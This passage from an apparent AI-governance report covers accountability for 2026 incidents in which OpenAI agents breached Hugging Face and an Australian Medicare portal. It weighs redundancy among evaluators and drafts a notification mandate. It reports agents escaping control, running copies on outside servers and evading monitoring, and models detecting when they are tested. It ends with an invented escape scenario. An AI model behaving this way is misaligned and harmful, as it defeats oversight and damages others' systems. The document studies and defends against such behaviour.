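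| Investigation | METR and Redwood; American and Australian authorities | Invitation; official discretion |
| Remedy or sanction | California, in a lawsuit still undecided | Official discretion |

The companies did most of the risk assessment themselves. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents. Anthropic said it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusion into an Australian government site. California's law requires summaries of risk assessments for internal use, but it does not require companies to search old records for intrusions at foreign agencies.

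OpenAI also set its own rules on when to tell the public about incidents. An email among Australian officials cites news reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a little more investigation. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that Kwon told the inquiry OpenAI had been trying to find a standard for its "voluntary actions". He supported mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations. By then the company had reported a later incident to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, much faster than it had given warning in August.

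Each organisation's immediate response relied on its control of the machines. Hugging Face and Services Australia could protect their own systems, and OpenAI could stop models running on its computers. This was enough because the agents did not survive elsewhere in a form that nobody could shut down. The incidents did not test whether anyone was responsible for a joint response, as a model running on rented servers in several countries would have.

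#### The investigators

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment. Their report, published on 26 August, described how roughly 700 agents came to join the attack.

The researchers mainly examined the week from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July. They also did not establish when OpenAI first knew about the behaviour, the fact that matters most for blame. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, complained that the researchers could not question the internal model behind 95% of the attack activity. Because they were there at OpenAI's invitation, they could not insist on questioning it.

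Hawley opened his own investigation on 9 September as chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. He gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He had no duty to investigate, and another chairman might not have done so. On 10 September Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). His request suggests that the agencies did not already have it.

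On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes this as the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue agents. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents, which METR could not do. But the FTC's mandate is to protect consumers, and it does not easily cover a foreign health agency that never bought anything from OpenAI. The attorneys general of 15 other states, led by Iowa's, also asked OpenAI for information. Several authorities may therefore question the company about the same week in July, while none is responsible for finding out what happened in the laboratories over the whole year.

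Australia's joint parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in public. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, declined to attend and sent Kwon, who apologised. The hearing held OpenAI only partly accountable, because the committee could impose no consequences beyond embarrassment.

### The United Nations

In September the UN's scientific panel presented a brief on AI agents and the risk of humans losing control of them. The brief treats loss of control as a practical threshold rather than a doomsday scenario, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions had come together in a real system that summer: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel added that although the attack on Hugging Face eventually ended, this was no assurance that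 people could control such agents today.

The panel's experts did what their mandate asks within about two months of OpenAI's admission. They gave governments a common account of the problem and called for safeguards that cover both the model and the systems around it. The panel can only report, so it could not enter a laboratory or compel a company to hand over its records.

The Security Council met on 23 September, with Altman, other technology executives and Bengio among the speakers. IPS Journal reports that nobody except the representatives of member states spoke for civil society or the Global South. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". His remark is a good argument for giving outsiders access to the laboratories, but the United States used the meeting to reject global governance.

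More than 20 countries, led by Finland and Norway, had proposed compulsory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency for frontier AI. IPS Journal's contributor argues that the Council should have considered this proposal, and mentions reports that the United States and China are working on an emergency mechanism. A mechanism between those two countries could help prevent a misunderstanding, but Australia would not have learned of the Medicare incident through it.

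Australia's delay arose because no international body had the task of receiving OpenAI's report and passing it on, and had nothing to do with the Council's politics. The Council could not respond in August to a breach that its members had not heard of. In November, the signatories of the Paris Call still went no further than seeing value in exploring a mechanism for sharing such information.

### Legal action since October

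California Attorney General Bonta responded most forcefully. On 30 September he served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, in an inquiry that also covered other OpenAI incidents (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

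The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which was written for AI. It does not cite Senate Bill 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from the conduct. OpenAI responds that he has singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has cooperated and published detailed reports. No court has yet decided whether careless testing of a model can be a public nuisance.

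If Bonta wins, a court order could improve safety for people far outside California, since OpenAI trains models for use worldwide. That benefit would be a lucky result of where the company has its headquarters. Australia could not have required him to sue, and he has no authority over a laboratory with no connection to his state.

Australia found no comparable law to use. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken none of the country's current laws. But the federal police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. By then the prime minister, several other ministers and the national cyber agencies had known about the breach for weeks. Any of them could have reported it, but each apparently assumed that doing so was unnecessary or somebody else's job.

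On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, but it did not publish the review's findings. It plans a regulator that can impose significant penalties and is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a set time, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a site that tracks AI incidents. This is more cautious than some headlines suggested. By the end of the year, ministers expect national standards to settle how companies must notify the government. They expect legislation to follow in 2027. Until then, a company that finds its agent inside an Australian system faces much the same choice as OpenAI did in August.

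### Was the gap narrow?

One could read these events as evidence that existing authorities are enough. Within four months of OpenAI's admission, a state had sued, a federal agency had opened an industry-wide investigation and a parliament had questioned a senior executive. Officials could use general laws on nuisance and consumer protection, while the laws on AI covered few of the facts. The 48-hour report to New South Wales suggests that OpenAI also changed its behaviour. On this reading, governments should lower the thresholds in their reporting laws, set short deadlines and make no other changes.

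This view is strongest when applied to investigating and sanctioning American companies. Prosecutors normally have discretion, and it would be unreasonable to call every crime ungoverned because a prosecutor may decline to charge someone. California had the authority to act, the power to gather evidence and, eventually, the will to act.

Mandates were much weaker for the stages before an investigation. No outside body had to check OpenAI's testing arrangements before July, and no rule clearly obliged the company to warn Australia. General international law may have placed a duty of care on the United States, but nobody was responsible for checking in advance whether it had met that duty. If OpenAI had not sent its email, no official in Canberra or Washington would have had a duty to discover the breach.

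The known cases are likely to make the system look more responsive than it is, because incidents become public when a victim notices them or a company admits them. Bonta's figure of more than 80 suggests that most losses of control have received little outside scrutiny, though many of them may have been trivial. OpenAI had strong reasons to be candid by September because senators and the press were already asking questions. A laboratory in a less open country might not face that pressure.

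The second reading, that governments responded late, nationally and by choice, is therefore more accurate for loss of control. Support for it is limited, because nobody knows whether an earlier warning would have changed the outcome in Australia, where the breach did little harm. But a government with a more dangerous system exposed would have needed the warning in June. None of the deadlines in force could have required one before mid-August, because they start only once the company notices what its model did.

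## When overlapping bodies protect against gaps

Hugging Face noticed the July attack on its computers before OpenAI, by its own account, knew that its agents were responsible. Either company could have noticed the attack, and it was enough that one did. A month earlier, OpenAI and Services Australia both missed the Medicare breach when it happened.

*Redundancy* means that more than one body can perform the same function, so that if one fails, another can still do it. If redundancy worked well enough, states could leave the many bodies that deal with AI as they are and rely on one to catch what another misses. Relying on this is reasonable only under certain conditions.

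### The case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for overlap in a 1969 article, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau had been on a flight whose pilot landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because other features of the aircraft could compensate for it. Administrative reformers of his time, by contrast, wanted government to give each task to one agency and considered a second agency wasteful.

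An organisation with no backups needs every part to work. If a process has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only about 37% of the time, according to Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022). Backups make failure less likely. Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's ideas in the 1980s, imagined a car with independent brake circuits that each fail one time in ten. Two circuits would fail together one time in 100, and three one time in 1,000 (quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*).

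If each of n bodies independently has probability p of missing a danger, the chance that all of them miss it is pⁿ. With three bodies and p = 0.2, that is 0.008.

Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) uses the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 as an example. The mission needed six helicopters and the commanders sent eight, but they called it off after three dropped out. A ninth helicopter might have saved the mission, but all eight flew through the same dust storms, and aircraft that fly together do not fail independently.

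Landau also valued overlap as a way to find mistakes. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he argued that an organisation with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its own errors. The blog gives the example of the American military, which paid an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch and had little to compare that price with until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

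Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, defended *polycentric* governance, in which many centres of decision-making act independently. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren had used the term in 1961 to describe American cities, whose many separate authorities critics considered chaotic. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested that criticism by comparing policing in similar Indianapolis neighbourhoods, and found that small suburban forces generally served residents better than the large city force. Later research across many cities suggested that small forces did well at patrolling, but that crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale.

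Testing a frontier model requires scarce specialists and expensive computing, so it is more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a street. Ostrom's findings therefore do not imply that every country should build a full testing institute. They fit better with her later argument that cities, companies and national governments should start cutting emissions without waiting for a global climate treaty.

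The Carnegie Endowment makes a similar case for AI, arguing that separate institutions can work on several problems at once, each can choose the members it needs, and states can begin with non-binding agreements. But it warns that without coordination, such institutions may leave gaps and make it harder to hold governments to account. Regulators who never exchange findings cannot correct each other's mistakes. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren regarded separate centres as a system only to the extent that they took account of each other, whether by competing, making agreements or settling disputes.

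### When failures have a common cause

Three inspectors who rely on the same faulty test will all pass the same dangerous model. Engineers allow for this by assuming that a share b of each component's failures strikes all the components at once. The chance that all n bodies fail is then roughly

bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that all the bodies fail for separate reasons. With p = 0.2, b = 0.3 and three bodies, the chance that all three fail is about 0.063, nearly eight times the 0.008 expected if they were fully independent.

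| Number of bodies | No shared failures | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

If b is 0.3, a fourth or fifth body barely helps, because the chance of failure can't fall below bp, which is 6% here, however many bodies there are. Two bodies with b at 0.1 do better than any number with b at 0.3. A government might therefore gain more by making the existing evaluators less alike than by funding another one. Nobody has measured p or b for AI evaluators, so the figures only show how the two interact.

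Having several bodies gives no protection if none of them performs the needed function. A body with no access to a laboratory will miss whatever the laboratory hides, so its p is 1, and multiplying 1 by itself still gives 1. (The formula with b is an approximation for small p and does not apply here.) If ten organisations work on AI safety but only one can inspect a laboratory, the chance that all ten miss a danger inside it is that one organisation's p, not p¹⁰.

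A second body also helps only with the step it duplicates. Suppose a warning works only if someone detects an intrusion, someone reports it abroad, and someone in the foreign government passes the report to the right office. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the warning gets through 51% of the time. A second, independent detector raises this to 61%. But if nobody reports the intrusion abroad, the warning fails no matter how many detectors there are.

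### How extra bodies can do harm

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could mean less security. He identified three ways redundancy can backfire: common-cause failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan's example of common-cause failure is the jet engine. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures were destructive. If each engine failed on one flight in ten, which is unrealistically often, an aircraft with one engine would crash on 10% of flights, one with two engines on 8.2%, and one with three on 11.5%. In the formula with b, an extra body is at worst useless, but here the third engine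 makes the aircraft less safe. According to Farnam Street, Boeing used this type of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

AI testing carries a similar danger. The intrusions by Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face all began in tests. Each additional evaluator that runs such tests on its own machines adds another place a model could escape from. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines, but then they depend on the developer's security.

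People and agencies can shirk because, unlike engines, they know about each other. Each may do less because it expects the others to do the work, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

Overcompensation means taking greater risks because one feels protected. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint of its booster rockets. Engineers feared that cold weather would make the first ring slow to seal, but their managers withdrew the objection to launching after an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold affected both rings. Other researchers attribute the disaster more to pressure to launch, or to NASA's gradual acceptance of known faults. An AI company might likewise give its agents more freedom because several outsiders had tested them, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

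#### How strong the effects are

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result on shirking depended on the numbers he had assumed. Sagan assumed that one guard stops 75% of attacks and that each new guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

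| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | 85% kept each time | 95% kept each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found his version more plausible because so many real sites employ large guard forces, but he acknowledged that there was no public data on how strong shirking is and suggested measuring it in mock attacks. He also pointed out that guards can make each other more effective. They are more likely to stand and fight if they are not hopelessly outnumbered, and a larger force can require two people to be present for every critical task. Similarly, a regulator might find it easier to confront a powerful company if others were likely to support the regulator.

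In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three problems separately. Adding guards reduced security only when attackers could infiltrate the guard force, which is a common-cause failure. Shirking wasted effort on its own and also made infiltration worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it left more dangerous sites to protect. The mild result for shirking depends on assuming that a guard's effectiveness never drops below 55% of normal, whereas Sagan let it fall to zero. The policy that worked in the simulation was to improve supervision as the number of guards grew. For AI evaluators, that would mean checking their security and their tests as well as adding more evaluators.

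### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

*Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's theory to cover two kinds of error. NASA can launch a shuttle that it should have held back, or hold back one that was safe to launch. Redundancy can reduce either error, depending on how many bodies have to agree, but reducing one usually increases the other.

Suppose three evaluators judge new AI models. Each wrongly approves 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

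| Rule | Dangerous models that get through | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluator decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| One approval out of three is enough | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The 0.8% figure (pⁿ) therefore depends on every evaluator having a veto. A national regulator can veto a model only in its own market. The company may release it elsewhere, and an escaped model can cross borders. For loss of control, three national approval systems may work more like the bottom row of the table, where each additional evaluator gives a dangerous model another chance to get through.

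Giving each body a veto would also hold back more than a quarter of safe models, including some that could help doctors or defend computer networks. Governments could reserve the veto for the few models whose escape would do the most damage. Any body should be able to raise an alarm on its own, though, because a false alarm usually does much less harm than a missed one.

### Who tests the same models

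The overlap between bodies is most visible in model testing. In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 a month later. METR and Apollo Research have tested models from both companies, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models.

This work has since grown. The British institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 systems, according to the World Internet Conference. Institutes from several countries have also run joint tests, and in February 2026 their network published points of agreement on how to automate evaluations. But fewer than 40% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable arrangements for red teaming, or attacking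 AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Four or more evaluators, including the company itself, may test a model from a leading American company. How much protection they add depends on what they have in common.

The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, and METR also uses it. Shared software saves work and makes results easier to compare, which the World Internet Conference wants from coordinated evaluation. But an error in a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it. Evaluators could report results in a common format while designing some tests separately. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic was valuable partly because each company used tests it had developed itself.

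American and British evaluators have mostly relied on voluntary agreements with AI companies, so a company can restrict what all of them see. In 2025, METR cautioned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time and only with simple supporting software. Having several evaluators offers little protection if a company gives them all too little time, or an earlier version of the model than the one it later uses.

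Evaluators' funding is more varied. Governments pay for the national institutes, while METR relies on donations. Funding overlaps more among the non-profits, since Apollo Research and Redwood Research have both received grants from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Evaluators also draw on the same small pool of experts. The founder of METR, the American institute's first head of AI safety and the British institute's chief technology officer had all worked at OpenAI. That experience makes them better at the job but may also give them similar blind spots.

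The model itself could also cause evaluators to fail together. Apollo Research reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified when its behaviour was being tested. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass every evaluator's tests, even if the evaluators had different methods and funders. The evidence is mixed, since Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness as weakly implausible in the models they reviewed.

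Shared access is probably the most serious of these weaknesses today. Evaluators can change their software or find new donors, but they cannot examine a model that a company keeps from them.

### Functions with one performer or none

Testing is only part of risk assessment. For an American company's unreleased model, the number of bodies able to perform each of the seven functions varies greatly.

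| Function | Who can perform it | Limits on the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company and evaluators it invites; the UN panel from published evidence | The company decides who gets access |
| Standard-setting | The company, its home state and, arguably, the EU | Few binding rules cover internal use |
| Verification | No outside body with a clear right to check the model | – |
| Incident notification | The company, or a victim that notices | No body has to pass warnings abroad |
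| Response | The company, cloud providers and victims | Each controls only its own machines |
| Investigation | Federal and state authorities, Congress and invited researchers | Much of the evidence is in the company's records |
| Remedy or sanction | Federal and state authorities; victims in court | Few of the laws were written for AI |

Authorities overlap most after harm has occurred, when several can investigate or sue. If one drops its case for political reasons, another may continue. They overlap much less before harm occurs, and no body clearly performs verification.

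National figures can give a misleading impression of safety. The World Internet Conference found standard-setting arrangements in most of its 24 countries, but most of these apply to different companies or markets, so they do not add up to many layers of protection around one laboratory. A Japanese standard, for example, does little to catch an error missed under Californian law.

Most of the safeguards listed separately in the table relied on one company's knowledge. The company appears in every one of the first five rows except verification, and much of the evidence for the last two rows comes from its records. If it fails to notice or disclose an incident, several functions can fail at once. After the Medicare breach, Services Australia could not repair its portal, and no authority could investigate, until OpenAI sent its email.

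In a survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts assigned the highest responsibility to developers and governance actors. These are two separate safeguards only if governments can learn what is happening without relying on developers. The World Internet Conference recommends dividing responsibilities according to each actor's control over models, access to information and ability to respond. This makes sense for shutting a system down, which the company can do fastest. For verification, it would tend to give the job to the company that needs checking, unless governments first gave someone else access.

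### The price of duplication

Critics of overlap can point to cybersecurity, where American companies face many inconsistent reporting duties. In 2023 the US Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. The requirements differed in what counted as an incident, when companies had to report it and what the report had to contain. AI reporting could become similarly fragmented, since California, New York and the EU already have different deadlines and definitions. Multiple reports can also slow the response to an incident, because the engineers who know enough to complete them are often the people a company needs to contain it.

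Much of this burden comes from inconsistent rules rather than from having several recipients. The department recommended common definitions, a model form and a study of a single portal for reports. Governments could adopt a common form for AI incidents and automatically send each report to several authorities. The company would write only one report, and if an official at one authority overlooked it, the others would still have it. A portal that delivered reports to only one office would save just as much paperwork, but the system would depend on that office.

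Duplicate testing is harder to defend when evaluators repeat the same tests, because each repetition delays the release and may create another place from which the model could escape. Duplication is more valuable when evaluators use different methods or have different access. Even governments that dislike duplication accept it when failure would be intolerable. The blog Acquisition Talk blames the planning system of Robert McNamara, a former US defence secretary, for eliminating overlap, but one reader pointed out that he also supported the country's nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. Any one of the three could retaliate if an attack destroyed the other two.

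Merging the existing AI bodies into one would therefore remove some waste but also some useful second opinions. However, a second opinion on a model's abilities cannot make up for a missing duty to warn. Governments can get much of the benefit of overlap with little effort by sending the same information to more than one body. If OpenAI's email to Australia had also gone to the country's AI Safety Institute, the institute would not have had to wait nine days to hear of the breach.

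## What a targeted mandate must contain

Sending OpenAI's email to a second Australian office would have helped only if the staff there had known what they were required to do with it. States can set such duties in advance with a *targeted mandate*, which assigns one risk or function to a named body and leaves other bodies' powers in place.

A targeted mandate should be specific enough that, if something goes wrong, an outsider can tell from the founding document which body had to do what, and by when. This demands more than a coordinating role, which a body can fulfil by calling meetings even if nobody acts afterwards, or a statement of concern, which names a danger but nobody to deal with it. A targeted mandate is also narrower than that of a general agency, such as a world regulator for AI, which would take on many functions across the whole subject.

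### The parts

The mandate has to define the risk, or the body and its critics will argue over whether it covers a given event. The official definitions of loss of control are a poor starting point, since the narrowest would have excluded every known incident of 2026 and the broadest would include any chatbot that doesn't follow instructions.

The *trigger* is the event that turns a standing task into an immediate one. It can be an incident, such as a model running on computers its developer does not control, or a capability threshold, such as a test showing that a model could copy itself. Without a trigger, the body chooses when to begin and may wait too long. Outsiders can verify an incident more easily, but if the incident is a strict loss of control, the trigger comes too late. A capability threshold comes earlier, but a company can avoid triggering it by not running the test, so the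 mandate must also require testing.

States should also specify which functions the body performs. If they only tell it to "address loss of control", it may settle for research and conferences because these are uncontroversial. Each function needs matching powers. To pass on warnings, a body must be able to question companies and reach officials at night. Responding to an emergency requires much stronger powers. According to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants the government to be able to direct AI companies and restrict access to their models in a crisis. A power to convene companies and governments is weaker but still useful, because each may control only some of the machines involved.

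Access also affects what a body can detect. Bollinger and colleagues rated 12 possible signs of loss of control by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they reveal. Conversations that users publish score high on both, and outsiders can already collect them. Unexpected connections or copies on other machines reveal just as much, but they are hard to monitor unless regulators have access to private data, which makes monitoring highly feasible.

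A mandate should make the most important actions compulsory and set a deadline for them. If a body is only allowed to act, nobody can tell whether its silence is a decision or an oversight. The body should also be responsible for whatever no one else covers, as the provider of last resort is in humanitarian aid. Otherwise every participant can do its own part correctly while a victim in a non-member state is told nothing. The duty to warn can be almost unconditional, but few states would accept an unlimited duty to contain a runaway system.

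A desk staffed around the clock needs about five people per seat, since a week has 168 hours and one person works fewer than 40 of them. If the money runs out, the desk may exist in name only. Mengesha warns that without continuous investment, monitoring dwindles to periodic check-ins. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most useful structural step. The body must also answer to a forum, or it will be the only judge of its own missed warnings.

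A mandate also needs rules for which body leads when a loss of control is also a cyberattack or a nuclear emergency. Without them, two bodies may give conflicting instructions, or each may leave the case to the other. Finally, it needs a review date, so that a threshold written for today's models does not remain in force after those models are replaced. This should not be an expiry date, because if a mandate lapses unless all members renew it, any one of them can end it by doing nothing.

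### Designated owners in Britain and the United States

National governments have long named owners for risks. In Britain, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, designates a lead department for each kind of emergency. The UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists 46 kinds, from drought to the disruption of financial services. A lead department assesses the risk, tries to prevent it, prepares for it, and leads the response and recovery, though the lead can change between phases. Its minister answers to Parliament. The business department also names an official as the owner of each risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Business and Trade* (2025). If nobody knows which department should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister which to choose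 and leads in the meantime if necessary.

This system has most of the parts of a good mandate on paper, but Britain was still unprepared for COVID-19 after ranking a pandemic among its gravest security risks for a decade. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found the lead-department principle sound in theory but found that it caused departments to plan in isolation. One witness pointed out that the education department had no specific policy for a pandemic. The Cabinet Office secretariat, whose director described its approach as "carrot rather than stick", could not compel departments to work together, and nobody formally audited their plans. The committee also blamed Parliament for scrutinising the plans too passively.

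A list of owned risks also leaves out any risk its compilers have not imagined. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed 300 airports in 12 European countries. Neither the 2008 nor the 2010 edition of Britain's public risk register had mentioned volcanoes. The government's chief scientific adviser at the time told the committee that "nobody had thought about any risk from volcanoes in Iceland". The 2023 list includes volcanoes, but only the kind of emergency Britain had already had, "eruptions resulting in disrupted air traffic".

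The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with "the spirit" of the Lords' report. The public inquiry into COVID-19 went further and called for abolishing the lead-department model in emergencies that affect the whole system, according to Markson's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (2025). Ministers kept the model, arguing that duplicating departments' responsibilities at the centre would make those responsibilities less clear. But the Cabinet Office now co-leads on such risks and has internal plans with thresholds for taking over the response (UK Government, 2025).

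The government also promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish what it expects of lead departments. In July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) postponed this until the autumn. Britain has therefore been quicker to name the departments responsible than to set out their duties.

Under a 2024 US presidential memorandum, each of 16 critical infrastructure sectors has a sector risk management agency, such as the Treasury for finance and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Mengesha values these agencies because they bring companies together through permanent channels before a crisis. However, their powers vary, and an agency can be clearly responsible for a sector without having clear authority to issue a particular order. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to check the cybersecurity of water systems during routine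 inspections. Three states and two industry groups challenged the instruction, a court suspended it, and the agency withdrew it.

Neither system clearly assigns the response to a loss of control. The British list of 2023 has no entry for AI, although it omits a few risks for national security reasons. In February 2026 a Cabinet Office minister, Dan Jarvis, told Parliament that the national register treated AI as a chronic risk and that the technology department's own AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An MP had also asked the technology department how the government coordinated its preparations for such scenarios. A minister there replied by describing research at the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for alignment projects (also on Parallel Parliament). The technology department appears to be responsible for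 assessing the risk, but neither minister named anyone who would lead in an emergency.

Responsibility for the damage is clearer than responsibility for its cause. If an escaped model cut off electricity in the United States or Britain, that country's energy department would take charge. But frontier AI is not one of the 16 American critical infrastructure sectors, so the sector system does not determine who would deal with the model itself. In Britain, the Cabinet Office would be responsible for finding someone to do so.

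### Legal routes

States could create an international mandate in several ways.

| Route | Likely speed | Whom it binds | Who takes part | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinterpreting an existing mandate | Weeks to months | Whomever the old mandate binds | Existing members | Security Council on Ebola, 2014 |
| Designation among agencies | Months | The agencies | Agencies that agree | Humanitarian clusters, 2005 |
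| General Assembly resolution | Months | UN bodies; only a recommendation to states | All UN members | UN scientific panel on AI, 2025 |
| Security Council resolution | Days to months, if no permanent member vetoes it | All UN members | 15 states decide | Terrorist financing, 2001 |
| New small body without a treaty | Months to two years | Nobody in law | Founders and those they admit | Financial Action Task Force, 1989 |
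| Protocol to an existing treaty | Usually years | States that ratify it | Usually parties to the treaty | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| New treaty | Months to decades | States that ratify it | Any state that joins | Nuclear notification, 1986 |

The Security Council best combines speed, legal force and global reach, but only when its permanent members agree. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, and it set up a committee to monitor progress. Few AI incidents short of a catastrophe would produce that level of agreement.

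Treaties vary widely in how long they take to enter into force. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect within 16 months. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is still not in force, because it requires ratification by all of 44 named states. A treaty on AI incidents would similarly fail if it required ratification by every state with a frontier laboratory, though it would cover little without those states.

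A mandate without legal force can still have an effect if others penalize noncompliance. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, and its recommendations are not binding. But banks are wary of customers from countries on its lists, which gives governments a strong reason to comply. AI has no equivalent yet, though insurers or cloud companies might one day apply similar pressure.

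*International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, acknowledges that states now tend to extend existing rules and institutions rather than create new ones, and that American policy has shifted towards non-binding agreements. States could start incident notification in the same way, since a resolution or a designation can create a recipient for warnings within months. But each host state needs a national law to require companies to send warnings, and only a binding international rule can require states to pass such laws.

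### A model mandate

The draft mandate below covers only the notification of loss-of-control incidents. States could give the mandate to a new or existing body, here called the Office.

1. The Office receives and passes on warnings about AI systems that act outside the control of the people responsible for them.
2. A company must report if its system enters another organisation's computers without permission, runs on machines the company does not control, or disables or deceives the company's monitoring. A deliberate test of such behaviour counts only if its effects spread beyond the test.
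3. Member states require companies by law to check the records of agents with internet access every three days. Companies must report within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds for suspicion, to their government and the Office at the same time, even if they do not yet know all the facts. Victims and cloud companies may report too.
4. Within two hours of a report, the Office must warn every state where affected machines may be. Each member names two contacts who are available at any hour.
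5. The Office may question companies, which must answer within 12 hours, and may call an emergency meeting of those concerned.
6. The Office remains responsible for a case until a national authority accepts it in writing. If nobody else warns a victim, the Office must, even in a non-member state.
7. Other bodies keep their powers. The Office does not inspect laboratories, order shutdowns or assign blame. In a nuclear or health emergency, it informs the competent body and follows its lead.
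8. Members pay for 24 posts, three years in advance. AI companies may not contribute.
9. Each year the Office publishes the number of reports and every deadline it missed. A state that received a late warning, or none, can demand a written explanation within 30 days. Members may dismiss the director.
10. Members review the trigger after one year and the whole mandate after three. Both remain in force until members change them.

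The 24 posts allow for two people on duty at all times (ten posts), ten analysts, and four managers and lawyers. The Office would also need a common severity scale. Mengesha points to the IAEA's standard classification of nuclear incidents, which lets officials in different countries interpret a report quickly without first agreeing on what its terms mean.

#### One incident, hour by hour

In this invented case, a company in state P is testing an agent that buys office supplies. P, Q and R have accepted the mandate, and S has not.

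| Hour | Event | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday, 18:00) | The agent uses a leaked password to enter a supplier's network in Q, then starts a copy of itself on a rented server in R. Nobody notices. | – |
| 61 (Monday, 07:00) | A routine check of records reveals the intrusion. An engineer stops the agent on the company's machines but cannot tell whether the copy is still running. | 3 |
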